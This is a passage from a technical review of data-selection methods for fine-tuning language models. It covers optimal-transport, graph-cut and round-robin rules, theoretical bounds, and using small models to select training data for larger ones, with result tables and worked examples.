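Round-robin selection avoids this problem because it uses only the order of the candidates within each query. Ivison and colleagues cycle through the queries until they fill the budget. With TyDiQA's nine query examples and a budget of 10,000, each query gets about 1,111 training examples.

The equal shares are also a weakness, since a query that nothing in the pool can help gets as many examples as any other. Round-robin doesn't check for redundancy either, so if the pool held two copies of a, query 1 would get both in successive rounds.

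### Nearest neighbours with a density penalty

Liu, Karbasi and Rekatsinas (2024), in *TSDS*, treat selection as an optimal transport problem, which looks for the cheapest way to move a quantity from one set of points to another. Each of the $M$ query examples starts with a probability of $1/M$ and distributes it over the candidates. Let $\gamma_{ij}$ be the probability that moves from query $i$ to candidate $j$, and $d_{ij}$ the distance between their features. The method minimises

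$$\frac{\alpha}{C}\sum_{i,j}\gamma_{ij}\,d_{ij}+(1-\alpha)\,G(\gamma)$$

where $C$ is a scaling constant. The sum is the cost of moving probability to distant candidates. $G$ penalises uneven distributions, because otherwise each query would give everything to its nearest candidate. The setting $\alpha$ controls the balance between the two.

If $G$ measures the largest departure from an even spread, the solution divides each query's probability equally among its $K$ nearest candidates. $K$ grows until the added distance outweighs the benefit of spreading further. In the worked example, $K=1$ gives a and c a probability of one half each. With $K=2$, b gets a quarter from each query, for a total of one half, and ranks ahead of a and c, which get a quarter each.

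Duplicates distort this scheme. If 100 of a query's nearest candidates are copies of one example, that example gets 100 times as much probability as any other neighbour. Liu and colleagues correct for this by estimating how crowded the space around each candidate is:

$$\rho(x)=\sum_{x'}\max\!\Big(1-\frac{\text{dist}(x,x')^2}{h^2},\,0\Big)$$

The sum includes $x$ itself, so a candidate with no neighbour within distance $h$ has a density of 1, and one with two exact copies has a density of 3. Each candidate counts as $1/\rho$ examples. The 100 copies have a density of 100 each, so together they get the same probability as one ordinary neighbour.

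TSDS samples its training examples according to these probabilities and resamples them every epoch. Nayak and colleagues instead keep the candidates with the highest probabilities. Sampling includes the duplicated example about as often as any other, but ranking puts all 100 copies near the bottom and may exclude them all.

On the LESS pool, with LESS-style gradients, TSDS had the following average scores over MMLU, TyDiQA and BBH for Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B:

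| Share of pool | Random | LESS | TSDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 49.9 | 51.0 | 53.1 |
| 1% | 50.5 | 52.7 | 54.3 |
| 5% | 51.5 | 53.4 | 54.1 |

The untuned models averaged 49.0, and those tuned on the full pool averaged 49.5. TSDS's lead over LESS shrinks from 2.1 points to 0.7 as the budget grows. Among the Mistral-7B models, however, the untuned one still scored highest on MMLU and BBH. TSDS also trains on more distinct examples than LESS because it draws a new sample for each epoch. To check whether this explained its lead, Liu and colleagues trained both methods for a single epoch on 4% of the pool, and TSDS still scored higher in five of six cases.

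The TSDS paper also tests the density penalty in a different setting, continuing the pretraining of a small language model on text selected from 150 million passages. When 1% of the passages were copied 1,000 times, so that copies outnumbered the original pool ten to one, every method without the penalty lost more than two points on average, while TSDS held steady. Copies that made up less than a tenth of the pool had little effect on any method. The penalty protects against severe duplication, but it may matter less for a pool like Tulu V2, from which Ivison and colleagues had already removed exact duplicates.

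Results in these tests were similar with about 70 to 1,000 neighbours per query. But when all of a query's probability went to its single nearest neighbour, the score on a biomedical classification task fell from 76.7 to 67.7.

### Unbalanced optimal transport

Ordinary optimal transport fixes how much mass leaves each point in one set and how much arrives at each point in the other. That suits two sets that should match completely, but most of a candidate pool is irrelevant to the target. Unbalanced optimal transport replaces the fixed amounts with penalties for departing from them. In Nayak and colleagues' version, all of each query's mass must still go to candidates, but the penalty on the candidates' side is weak enough that irrelevant candidates can receive almost none. An entropy term spreads each query's mass over several candidates. The rule then selects the candidates that receive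 the most.

With the settings they use, the solution is close to a simple formula. If $s_{ij}$ is the similarity between query $i$ and candidate $j$, then candidate $j$ receives about

$$m_j\approx\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{e^{s_{ij}/0.02}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}/0.02}}$$

A rise of 0.02 in similarity multiplies what a candidate receives from a query by 2.7. In the worked example, candidate a receives almost everything from query 1 and candidate c almost everything from query 2, so this rule makes the same selection as round-robin. On a real pool the two rules can differ. A candidate close to several queries receives a share from each, and when a query has a thousand equally good matches, each match receives so little that few of them may rank high enough for selection.

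### Graph cuts and synthetic examples

The transport formula compares candidates only with queries, so two copies of a good example receive the same amount and the rule selects both. QSGS (Query-based Submodular functions with Gradient-guided Synthesis), which Zhao and colleagues developed, penalises similarity within the training set directly. It looks for the subset $S$ that maximises

$$f(S)=\sum_{x\in S}\text{Rel}(x)-\lambda\sum_{\substack{x,x'\in S\\x\neq x'}}w(x,x')$$

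$\text{Rel}(x)$ is the sum of candidate $x$'s scores over all query examples, and $w(x,x')$ is one plus the cosine similarity of two candidates' gradients, averaged over checkpoints and weighted by learning rate. The objective is a graph-cut function, which is submodular, so an example adds less to a larger set than to a smaller one.

The algorithm builds the set one example at a time. At each step it adds the candidate with the largest gain,

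$$\text{Rel}(x)-2\lambda\sum_{x'\in S}w(x,x')$$

Suppose that in the worked example $\lambda=0.25$ and a and b have nearly the same gradient, with $w=1.9$ between them and $w=1.1$ between c and each of them. The algorithm takes b first because it has the highest sum. Adding a would then increase the objective by 1.0 − 0.5 × 1.9 = 0.05, and adding c would increase it by 0.7 − 0.5 × 1.1 = 0.15, so the algorithm adds c. The graph cut therefore selects b and c, the only pair that neither the maximum rule nor round-robin chose.

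Some randomised algorithms for this kind of problem guarantee a result within a constant factor of the best possible. Zhao and colleagues use a simpler step-by-step procedure and acknowledge that the guarantee doesn't cover their method.

Their main experiments select 0.5% of the pool, which is about 1,350 examples for the Llama-2 and Mistral models. The Llama-3 experiments use a larger pool. The table shows averages over MMLU, TyDiQA and BBH. The untuned scores come from Xia and colleagues, whose full-pool scores for the two older models are identical to those Zhao and colleagues report.

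| Model | No fine-tuning | Random 0.5% | LESS 0.5% | QSGS 0.5% | Full pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 43.4 | 43.0 | 44.6 | 46.8 | 49.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 55.6 | 54.1 | 55.5 | 57.0 | 57.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | | 65.5 | 66.0 | 67.0 | 68.9 |

QSGS beat LESS in all nine combinations of model and benchmark. On Mistral-7B it matched the full pool with 1,350 examples, but the full pool was a weak baseline because training on it had made the model worse at two of the three benchmarks. The QSGS model scored below the untuned model on MMLU (60.4 against 62.4) and BBH (53.2 against 54.9), so its gain over the untuned model came entirely from TyDiQA.

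As with TSDS, QSGS's advantage over LESS is larger at small budgets. On MMLU with Llama-2-7B, the gain was 0.9 points at 5% of the pool, 2.2 at 1% and 2.7 at 0.5%. This fits the idea that redundant examples do more harm when each example takes up a larger share of the budget. However, Zhao and colleagues did not compare QSGS with round-robin or TSDS, so it's unclear whether penalising redundancy works better than balancing the queries. Liu and colleagues had reached an average of 47.2 with Llama-2-7B on the same pool and budget, although their LESS baseline was also higher, at 45.8.

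Most of the gain comes from the graph cut. On MMLU with Llama-2-7B, replacing a plain ranking with the graph cut raised the score from 45.9 to 47.4, and synthetic examples raised it further to 47.9. A weak penalty worked best, one that excluded near-duplicates without overriding relevance.

The choice of objective also matters. Facility location, a common submodular objective that scores a set higher when each target example has a close match in it, did worse than the plain ranking. After about ten selections, every target example had a close match, so further candidates added little and the remaining choices were close to random.

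Compressing the gradients to 1,024 dimensions for the similarity penalty gave the best score, and leaving them uncompressed lowered it to 45.1. This is hard to explain. Zhao and colleagues suggest that similarities shrink towards zero in very high dimensions, which would make the penalty useless, and that compression restores them. But a random projection preserves similarities on average and only adds random error, so it shouldn't make similar examples look more alike.

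The synthetic examples address a different limitation, which is that the pool may contain nothing useful for part of the target task. QSGS measures what is missing by subtracting from the average query gradient $\bar g$ everything that a combination of the selected gradients can reproduce:

$$r=\bar g-\text{proj}_{\text{span}(S)}\,\bar g$$

If the selected gradients cover only the first two of three dimensions and $\bar g$ is (1, 2, 3), the residual $r$ is (0, 0, 3). The warm-up model then generates 100 candidate examples for each poorly covered subtask, using the query examples as a guide. QSGS adds at most ten of these in total, choosing those whose gradients point most nearly along $r$. Adding all the candidates gave a lower score than using the graph cut alone.

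This measure of coverage has two weaknesses. A combination may use negative multiples of a selected gradient, although ordinary training never takes a step to increase the loss on an example. The measure also depends heavily on the size of the set. At a 5% budget, 13,500 gradients would normally span all 8,192 dimensions of the compressed space, so the residual would be zero however poorly the set suited the task. Zhao and colleagues also note that the procedure does not check whether the synthetic answers are correct.

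### Several target tasks at once

The differences in scale between queries become a bigger problem when one training set has to serve several tasks. Dai and colleagues designed BIDS (Balanced and Influential Data Selection) for this case. It first puts all the queries on the same scale. If $A_{ij}$ is the score of candidate $i$ for query $j$, and $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are the mean and standard deviation of that query's scores over the pool, the normalised score is

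$$\tilde A_{ij}=\frac{A_{ij}-\mu_j}{\sigma_j}$$

BIDS then builds the set one example at a time. For each candidate, it compares the normalised scores with the average scores of the examples selected so far, and it adds the candidate with the largest improvement on any single query:

$$\max_j\Big(\tilde A_{ij}-\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{k\in S}\tilde A_{kj}\Big)$$

In the worked example, normalisation alone changes the choice. For query 2, c scores 1.0 standard deviation above the mean, while for query 1, a scores only 0.7 above it, so BIDS selects c first and then a.

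The table shows average scores over the seven benchmarks in their experiment with Llama-3-8B. "Normalised maximum" means BIDS without the step-by-step comparison.

| Share of pool | Random | Maximum rule | Normalised maximum | BIDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 43.4 | 43.9 | 44.3 | 44.6 |
| 10% | 44.9 | 44.4 | 45.6 | 46.0 |
| 15% | 45.7 | 45.2 | 45.7 | 46.1 |

The gains are small but consistent, and BIDS also did at least as well as the maximum rule at every budget on Mistral-7B. The Llama model averaged 47.1 after four epochs on the 15% of the pool that BIDS selected, compared with 46.9 after one epoch on the full pool. That lead comes from a test of following precise instructions, where the model trained on the BIDS selection scored 23.4 and the model trained on the full pool scored 17.5. The full-pool model did better on five of the other six benchmarks.

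BIDS selections had lower average influence on most tasks than those made with the maximum alone, yet they produced better models. Dai and colleagues take this as evidence that the effects of high-scoring examples don't just add up. But BIDS does little about exact duplicates. Once it has selected 1,000 examples, adding one more barely changes the average, so a copy of that example loses only about 0.1% of its value.

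Ivison and colleagues use round-robin selection to balance tasks. They score each candidate for a task by its maximum score over that task's query examples, then select the highest-scoring remaining candidate for each task in turn. Using hidden-state similarity, they selected 326,000 examples for seven tasks, and the model trained on them averaged 50.9. Averaging each candidate's scores over the tasks instead gave 47.9. Scores were consistently higher for GSM8K than for AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended requests, so mathematics examples displaced chat examples when the scores were averaged.

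Nayak and colleagues also selected training examples for several tasks at once, by pooling the query examples of all five targets and applying each rule to the combined grid. The results resembled those for single tasks. However, round-robin selection from the combined grid favours tasks with many query examples. BBH and MMLU-Pro supply 151 of the 184 queries and so get 82% of the budget, while GSM8K gets 4%.

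### The rules compared on the same features

Most of these methods change the features, the pool or the training as well as the selection rule. To isolate the rule, Nayak and colleagues computed one set of LESS features for Llama-2-7B and applied five rules to it: the maximum, round-robin, the two nearest-neighbour rules from TSDS and their own unbalanced transport. They selected 500, 1,000, 2,500, 5,000 and 10,000 examples for each of their five target tasks and trained three models for every combination.

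Round-robin tended to give the best benchmark scores at small budgets. At larger budgets, unbalanced transport and the nearest-neighbour rule with a density penalty did better. The maximum rule did worse than the others on three of the five tasks, and at large budgets it often had the highest query loss, probably because it chose examples close to only a few of the queries. Unbalanced transport had the lowest query loss on three tasks.

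A plausible reason for the change with budget is that round-robin selects every query's few best matches first, but at 10,000 examples it has to keep adding weak matches for queries with no good ones left. The transport rules can use that part of the budget for candidates that suit several queries.

Some of these patterns carried over to newer models. Round-robin on LESS features did best on BBH with Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B-Base, and unbalanced transport often did best on MMLU-Pro at high budgets with OLMo3-7B. Replacing cosine distance with the straight-line distance that TSDS uses made little difference to the nearest-neighbour rules.

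The pattern did not hold when Nayak and colleagues repeated the experiments with 200,000 examples from Dolci Instruct. No rule was consistently best across tasks, models or budgets, and random selection was competitive at the larger budgets. The advice to use round-robin for small budgets and transport for large ones is therefore supported only by the results from the Tulu V2 pool. There is broader evidence that the maximum rule performs poorly, since Dai and colleagues also found this on a very different pool.

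The choice among reasonable selection rules may matter little because many subsets are about equally good. Nayak and colleagues divided the tenth of the pool closest to the queries into ten groups and trained a model on 500 examples from each. The models' benchmark scores differed only slightly.

### Selection as a distance between sets

Nayak and colleagues argue that all these rules do approximately the same thing, which is to choose a subset whose features are close to those of the query set. They measure closeness with the Wasserstein distance $W$, the average distance that points must move to turn one set into the other when they are matched to make that average as small as possible. In the worked example, let the distance between a candidate and a query be one minus the score. The pair a and c is then 0.30 from the query set, b and c is 0.35, and a and b is 0.40. Round-robin chose the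 closest pair, while the maximum rule chose the most distant pair because it ignored query 2.

Their first theorem relates this distance to the average loss $L_T$ on a test set $T$. For a model trained on subset $S$ with query set $Q$, it states that with high probability

$$L_T(\theta_S)\le W(S,Q)+W(Q,T)+L_S(\theta_S)+\text{sampling error}+\tilde\lambda$$

Choosing a closer subset reduces $W(S,Q)$ and so lowers the upper bound on the test loss. Selection can still fail if the other terms are large. $L_S(\theta_S)$ is the model's loss on its own training data, which stays high if the examples contradict one another. The last term, $\tilde\lambda$, is large if no model trained on a subset of the pool does well on the training, query and test examples together.

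Closeness alone is a poor guide, though, because it doesn't measure variety. A training set made of equal numbers of copies of the nine TyDiQA query examples would have a distance of zero, but Llama-2-7B scored 52.8 after training on those nine examples, compared with 56.2 for the LESS selection.

The second theorem limits how much better the closest possible subset $S^*$ can be than a random sample of the same size $B$. It assumes that similar training sets produce models with similar test losses, so the gap in loss can't exceed a constant times the distance between the two sets. The proof splits that distance into three parts: from the random sample to the whole pool, from the pool to the query set, and from the query set to $S^*$. A larger random sample resembles the pool more closely, so the first part and the limit on the advantage both shrink as the budget grows.

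In $d$ dimensions, the main part of that decline is proportional to $B^{-1/d}$. With the 8,192 dimensions of LESS features, increasing the budget from 500 to 10,000 reduces this term by only 0.04%. Nayak and colleagues note that the effective dimension may be much lower; if it were ten, the reduction would be 26%. On MMLU-Pro, they found that the gap in loss between random and selected data narrowed as the budget grew, at a different rate for each rule.

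The theorem leaves out a simpler reason why selection's advantage shrinks as the budget grows. With a larger budget, any rule must include less relevant examples, and when the budget equals the pool size, selection has no advantage. In the theorem, however, a more distant $S^*$ raises the upper limit on the advantage. The distance from the pool to the query set doesn't depend on the budget, so the limit never reaches zero. Because the theorem gives only an upper limit, it doesn't guarantee that selection has any advantage.

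Several assumptions also fail for language models. The second theorem assumes that the loss has a single bowl-shaped minimum and that training reaches it, but neural networks have no such minimum, and fine-tuning usually stops after a few epochs. The first theorem assumes a loss that is bounded and symmetric in prediction and answer, and the usual loss on tokens is neither. It also relies on a result for independent random samples, although the selected examples depend on the queries. The required number of query examples is the furthest from practice. TyDiQA provides nine query examples, but for 90% confidence in 8,192 dimensions, the theorem requires at least an unspecified constant times a number with more than 10,000 digits.

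## Selecting with a small model to train a large one

Every selection rule starts from a grid of scores, but the model that computes them doesn't have to be the one the developer will train. For gradient methods, the compute needed for selection depends largely on the size of the scoring model. If a model with 135 million parameters could choose data for one with seven billion, the developer could avoid most of that compute.

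### What the two models must agree on

Selection compares a candidate's gradient with a query's gradient inside one model, and the selection rule uses only the resulting similarities. It therefore doesn't need to compare gradients across models of different sizes, which can't be done directly because the gradients have different numbers of entries.

Xia and colleagues state that data selected with one model should suit another if the inner products between the gradients of different examples are roughly equal in both models. Many selection rules require less than this. Round-robin selection, for example, uses only the order of the candidates for each query, so two models that rank the candidates the same way will select the same examples, even if their scores differ.

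For example, suppose the small model is the earlier toy model, with two parameters and a query gradient of (1, 2), and the large model has three parameters and a gradient of (1, 2, 2) for the same query.

| Candidate | Gradient in small model | Cosine with query | Gradient in large model | Cosine with query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 0.80 | (2, 1, 0) | 0.60 |
| B | (4, −2) | 0.00 | (2, −2, 1) | 0.00 |
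| C | (0.3, 0.6) | 1.00 | (1, 2, 1) | 0.95 |

Both models rank C first, A second and B last, so a developer could select with either.

Two models can be equally good at a task and still rank examples differently by influence. In *Influence-Preserving Proxies for Gradient-Based Data Selection in LLM Fine-tuning*, Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026) compressed a small four-layer classifier with a standard method and compared it with the original. Under light compression, the loss stayed fairly stable, but the influence ranking deteriorated much faster.

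LESSER's formula for the output layer holds for any weight matrix, as Chen and colleagues note. The inner product of two examples' gradients equals the inner product of their inputs to the matrix times the inner product of the error signals that come back from the loss. This suggests that two models will rank candidates alike if they agree on which pairs of texts have similar representations and which have similar errors, whether or not the models get the answers right.

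### Llama-2-7B selecting for other models

Xia and colleagues tested transfer by computing LESS scores with Llama-2-7B, then training Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B on the selected 5% of the pool. The table compares the results with those from training on random data and on data selected using each target model's own scores.

| Target model | Benchmark | Random 5% | Selected by the target model | Selected by Llama-2-7B |
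|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | MMLU | 53.4 | 54.0 | 54.6 |
| | TyDiQA | 53.0 | 54.6 | 57.5 |
| | BBH | 47.0 | 50.6 | 49.9 |
| Mistral-7B | MMLU | 60.0 | 61.8 | 60.6 |
| | TyDiQA | 56.9 | 60.3 | 61.7 |
| | BBH | 54.5 | 56.0 | 56.0 |

Training on the data Llama-2-7B selected beat training on random data in all six cases, by 2.6 points on average, compared with 2.1 points for data the target models selected themselves. Llama-2-7B's selections did better than the target model's own in three cases, equally well in one and worse in two. The clearest difference was on TyDiQA with Llama-2-13B as the target, where Llama-2-7B's selection scored 2.9 points higher and the standard deviations were below one point. On MMLU, however, both target models scored higher without any fine-tuning.

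Xia and colleagues take these results as support for their condition. The support is indirect, because benchmark scores don't measure whether the models ranked the candidates similarly. LESS and LESSER reach similar scores with almost entirely different examples, so a selection can transfer well even if selecting with the target model would have produced a different set.

### Smaller selectors from the Pythia family

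Pythia is a family of open models that share their training data and differ mainly in size. Xia and colleagues used three of them to select data for TyDiQA, then trained five Pythia models and Llama-2-7B on the selected data. They ran each combination only once. The table gives each target model's score with random data, then how far its scores with the alternatives were above or below that.

| Target model | Score with random 5% | Selected by Pythia-14M | Selected by Pythia-410M | Selected by Pythia-1B | Full pool | No fine-tuning |
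|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14M | 0.0 | 0.0 | +0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Pythia-410M | 7.8 | +0.9 | +1.6 | +1.0 | +0.8 | −4.0 |
| Pythia-1B | 12.3 | +0.6 | −0.8 | +4.9 | +1.4 | −3.1 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 27.2 | 0.0 | +0.8 | +3.7 | +8.3 | −10.1 |
| Pythia-12B | 14.9 | +2.8 | +4.5 | +17.7 | +18.3 | +2.5 |
| Llama-2-7B | 52.7 | −4.0 | +0.3 | −1.0 | +1.3 | −6.3 |

The 14-million-parameter model can't do TyDiQA at all, yet the data it selected worked as well as random data or slightly better for every Pythia model. This is weak evidence for Xia and colleagues' claim that it is an effective selector. Its largest gain, 2.8 points on Pythia-12B, is over a suspiciously low baseline, because random data left that model below its untuned score and far below the smaller Pythia-6.9B.

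Pythia-1B selected much better data than Pythia-14M. Its selections beat random data by 17.7 points when used to train Pythia-12B, and by an average of 3.2 points on the 410M, 1B and 6.9B models. On those three models, data selected with Pythia-14M beat random data by only 0.5 points.

Selecting data with Pythia models did not help Llama-2-7B. Compared with training on randomly selected data, Llama-2-7B scored 0.3 points higher when Pythia-410M selected the data, 1.0 lower with Pythia-1B and 4.0 lower with Pythia-14M. Xia and colleagues conclude that transfer between models can be unpredictable, especially when their capabilities differ as much as those of Pythia and Llama-2.

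### A broader test in 2026

Nayak and colleagues repeated this experiment with more selection models, five target tasks and three training runs for each result. The target model was again Llama-2-7B, and the selectors were Pythia-160M, Llama-3.2-3B, SmolLM-135M and SmolLM2-135M. They warmed up each selector separately on 10,000 examples, then used round-robin selection to fill budgets of 500 to 10,000 examples.

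Both SmolLM models matched or beat random selection on all five tasks, although they are about 50 times smaller than Llama-2-7B. They sometimes also beat Llama-2-7B's own selection. Pythia-160M did no better than random on several tasks, which is consistent with the earlier Pythia results. Llama-3.2-3B has fewer than half as many parameters as Llama-2-7B, but it selected better data for training Llama-2-7B than the larger model did on three of the five tasks.

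These results weaken the idea that a large gap in capability prevents transfer, since a 135-million-parameter model is far less capable than Llama-2-7B. The selector and the trained model don't need to be from the same family, since Llama-2-7B selected well for Mistral-7B. But the results don't suggest a simple way to choose a selector. Pythia-160M is slightly larger than the SmolLM models but did worse. SmolLM2-135M was pretrained on two trillion tokens and SmolLM-135M on 600 billion, but the extra pretraining helped on only some tasks. SmolLM2-135M did better at small budgets on tasks such as BBH and GSM8K, while SmolLM-135M was as good or better on the rest. Nayak and colleagues conclude that the role of pretraining remains unclear and that choosing a selection model needs more study.

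Agreement between the two models can't explain why a selector would do better than the target model itself, because a model agrees most with itself. One possible explanation is that LESS scores are noisy estimates of influence and some models produce less noisy ones. Llama-3.2-3B is newer than Llama-2-7B and may represent the texts better. The difference could also be due to chance. Many subsets close to the query set give similar benchmark scores, so small differences between selectors may mean little.

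A developer could check whether the small and large models rank examples similarly by scoring only a random 1% of the pool with both. Close agreement would be a good reason to trust the small model's selection. If the rankings differ, the result would be harder to interpret, because the small model's selection may still work just as well for training the large model.

### Agreement on whole datasets

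*Small-to-Large Generalization* (Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry, 2025) tested whether the training sets that give a small model a low loss also give a low loss to a model with 760 million parameters. The researchers pretrained models of several sizes on ten datasets and measured each model's loss on six test sets. Six of the datasets came from ordinary sources, such as Wikipedia, books and scientific articles, and selection methods had produced the other four.

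Losses correlated strongly between the large model and one with 57 million parameters, which had used 175 times less training compute. The smallest model, with about 40 million parameters and 370 times less compute, also agreed with the large model on four test sets, but less well on SQuAD and TriviaQA, which both test question answering. As with Pythia-14M, a model didn't have to be good at a task to be informative. On HellaSwag and COPA, two multiple-choice tests of common sense, some small models did no better than guessing, yet their losses still tracked the large model's across datasets.

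*Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) reports a similar result for gradients. The experiment trained GPT2-Small and GPT2-Large on 23 data recipes and summed the alignment between the training gradients and the validation-loss gradient over the first 2,000 steps. The recipe rankings from the two models had a correlation above 0.98 at small learning rates and above 0.8 at standard rates. The small model's gradient alignment also predicted the final loss of a well-tuned large model, with a correlation of about 0.88. The small model's own loss was a much worse predictor at higher learning rates, where the correlation fell below 0.4.

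### Why single examples are harder

Targeted selection has to rank individual examples, and agreement on datasets doesn't guarantee agreement at that level. Suppose each example's score is the sum of two parts. One depends on the example's source, varies between sources with a standard deviation of 1, and is the same in both models. The other is specific to the example and the model, and has a standard deviation of 10. Across single examples, the correlation between the two models' scores is

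$$\frac{1^2}{1^2+10^2}\approx 0.01$$

Averaging over 10,000 examples from each source reduces the second part's standard deviation from 10 to 0.1. The correlation between the averages is then

$$\frac{1^2}{1^2+0.1^2}\approx 0.99$$

In this case, the small model would almost always choose the right source, but its ranking of examples within a source would be useless for training the large model.

The datasets in these experiments also differ from one another more than most candidates in a pool do. Of the ten that Khaddaj and colleagues used, one consists of examples that a selection method had picked as most harmful, and another consists of documentation files from code repositories. Two models are more likely to both rank such a dataset below Wikipedia than to rank two arithmetic problems in the same order of usefulness.

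Khaddaj and colleagues looked at individual test examples. On HellaSwag, the small and large models' losses moved together across training datasets for the great majority of examples, but on SQuAD the agreement was weaker. This comparison is relevant to the query set because it measures how a training dataset affects one test question, but it doesn't show whether both models would give a particular training example the same score.

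Their experiments on data attribution address that question more directly. Using TRAK scores for image classifiers, they tested how well scores from a small network predict the outputs of a large one after training on random subsets of the data. On ImageNet, the linear datamodeling score was 0.21 with the large network's own scores and 0.19 with those of a network 1,000 times smaller. The small network's scores were nearly as good, but even the large network's own scores were not very accurate.

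They also used TRAK scores to select pretraining text for the 760-million-parameter language model, with SQuAD and LAMBADA (a test of predicting the last word of a passage) as targets. Selectors with 125 million to 760 million parameters all chose much better data than random selection did. However, the benefit started to shrink once the target model had about four times the selector's training compute, whereas losses on whole datasets had still agreed closely at a ratio of 175. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but the difference is what one would expect if ranking single examples requires a selector more similar to the target model.

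### Grouping examples by their loss curves

A small model can also guide selection without ranking the candidates. Yang, Mishra and colleagues (2024), in *SmallToLarge (S2L)*, use it to sort the pool into groups of examples that it learns in a similar way:

1. Train a small model on the pool, or on part of it, and record the loss on every example at regular intervals. The sequence of losses is the example's trajectory.
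2. Cluster the examples so that those with similar trajectories are together. Yang and colleagues use 100 clusters.
3. Draw the same number of examples at random from each cluster. If a cluster is too small, take all of it and divide the rest of the budget among the others.

S2L has no query set, so it can't pick out examples for one target task from a mixed pool. It suits a pool already in the right field, when the aim is to keep a varied sample. Taking equal numbers from each cluster gives rare kinds of example a larger share than random sampling would.

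Yang and colleagues justify the transfer with a theorem. Suppose two examples have trajectories within $\epsilon$ of each other on the small model, and each example's trajectory on the small model is within $\delta$ of its trajectory on the large model. Then the two trajectories on the large model are at most $\epsilon+2\delta$ apart. From this, they derive a bound on the distance between the examples' gradients on the large model.

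The theorem assumes much of what a developer would want to know, since $\delta$ is small only if both models learn each example in nearly the same way. The limit also contains a term for the curvature of the loss that remains even when the trajectories are identical, so two examples can have the same trajectory without having similar gradients. For example, a model may learn a geometry problem and a probability problem at the same rate while learning different things from each.

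The evidence for the clusters is stronger. Examples that shared a cluster on Pythia-70M also had similar trajectories to one another on Pythia-2.8B, even when the trajectories had different shapes on the two models. In MathInstruct, a collection of 262,040 mathematics problems, most clusters consisted mainly of problems on a single topic, although S2L had no access to the topic labels.

Yang and colleagues used Pythia-70M to select from MathInstruct for larger models. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

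| Target model | Examples selected | No fine-tuning | Random | S2L | Full pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 50,000 | 38.5 | 54.1 | 57.3 | 57.7 |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | half of the pool | 52.7 | not reported | 65.4 | 65.2 |
| Llama-2-7B | half of the pool | 8.1 | not reported | 48.2 | 50.4 |

On Phi-2, which is outside the Pythia family, S2L beat random selection by 3.2 points and nearly matched training on the full pool. Training on random problems raised the untuned model's average by 15.6 points, so most of the improvement came from training on mathematics rather than from selection. The Phi-2 runs also used as many training steps as training on the full pool, so they saved no training compute. With Pythia-410M as the target, training on 30,000 selected examples beat training on the full pool, but it repeated each example about 26 times.

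There is no random baseline for Llama-2-7B, so it is unclear whether Pythia, which failed as a selector for that model with LESS, is useful with S2L. S2L might tolerate a poor match between models because it only has to separate different kinds of problem, and an example in the wrong cluster makes the sample slightly less balanced. With LESS, a candidate that wrongly receives a high score takes the place of a useful one. Consistent with this explanation, GPT-2 and Pythia-160M worked about equally well as S2L selectors for Pythia-410M.

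### Making a small model from the target

Chen and colleagues' method, IProX, creates a small model by compressing the target model, rather than looking for an existing small model that agrees with it. They point out that developers know little about how existing small models learn from the data, and can choose only from the few sizes that a model family offers.

It replaces each weight matrix $W$ with the product of two thinner matrices. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and an inner width of 1,024, this halves the number of parameters. The usual way to choose the thinner matrices makes their product $\hat W$ as close as possible to $W$, counting every error equally. IProX instead minimises

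$$\big\|\,C_\delta^{1/2}\,(W-\hat W)\,C_h^{1/2}\,\big\|^2$$

where $C_h$ records which directions the inputs to the matrix usually take and how large they are, and $C_\delta$ does the same for the error signals. An error counts for more if it affects large inputs or outputs to which the loss is sensitive.

Suppose $W$ is diagonal with entries 3 and 2, and the compressed version can keep only one. Ordinary compression keeps the 3. But if the inputs to these entries are typically about 1 and 10, respectively, dropping the 3 changes the output by about 3 and dropping the 2 changes it by about 20, so IProX keeps the 2.

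Chen and colleagues prove that reducing this kind of error limits how much the influence scores can change. The proof covers small changes to one layer at a time, but the method may remove more than half of a model's parameters. A second stage therefore trains the compressed model to match the target model's gradients and stay close to its predictions.

With Qwen3-4B as the target, selecting data with a compressed 1.5-billion-parameter model led to better average performance than selecting with Qwen3-1.7B, the existing small model from the same family. On Llama-3.2, IProX did better than the other small selectors and needed less than half the compute of the full three-billion-parameter model. However, each new target model needs its own compressed selector. By contrast, LESS reused features computed with Llama-2-7B for two other models without processing the pool again.

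## Scores that need no gradients

Even with a compressed selection model, as in IProX, every candidate needs a backward pass. Several widely used scores need only a forward pass or word counts. Like GradFiltering, perplexity and instruction-following difficulty (IFD) do not use the query set. BM25, DSIR, text embeddings and hidden-state similarity compare each candidate with the query examples.

### Perplexity

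Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token. An answer with an average loss of 1.2 has a perplexity of 3.3, as if the model were choosing among 3.3 equally likely tokens at each position. Perplexity always rises with loss, so ranking candidates by either gives the same order.

The score takes one forward pass per candidate. Yin and Rush (2024) estimate in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* that a forward pass takes about a third of the compute needed for a gradient. Their estimate for Llama-2-7B on the LESS pool works out to 5.7 trillion operations per example.

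Developers select examples by perplexity in two ways. Top-perplexity selection takes the highest-scoring candidates, on the theory that the model has most to learn from them. Middle-perplexity selection takes candidates from the middle of the range, on the theory that the easiest examples teach nothing new and the hardest are often faulty. For example, *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (Shu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) defines the middle as the 30th to 60th percentiles. Perplexity measures only how unfamiliar a text is to the model, so a wrong answer, a garbled one and a correct solution to a new kind of problem can all have the same score.

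PPL-Factory, from Zhang and Gross (2026), in *PPL-Factory*, refines the score for mathematics problems. It computes the loss separately for the reasoning steps and the final answer, puts both on a common scale and adds them, with half as much weight on the answer:

$$s=\tilde s_{\text{reason}}+0.5\,\tilde s_{\text{answer}}$$

PPL-Factory's selection rule depends on the budget. If the developer can keep most of the data, it selects the easiest examples, which removes the hardest and possibly faulty ones. For small budgets, it draws at random from the middle of the difficulty range. With a budget of 10% of GSM8K's 7,473 training problems, it identifies a middle group of about 1,500 and trains on a random half of them.

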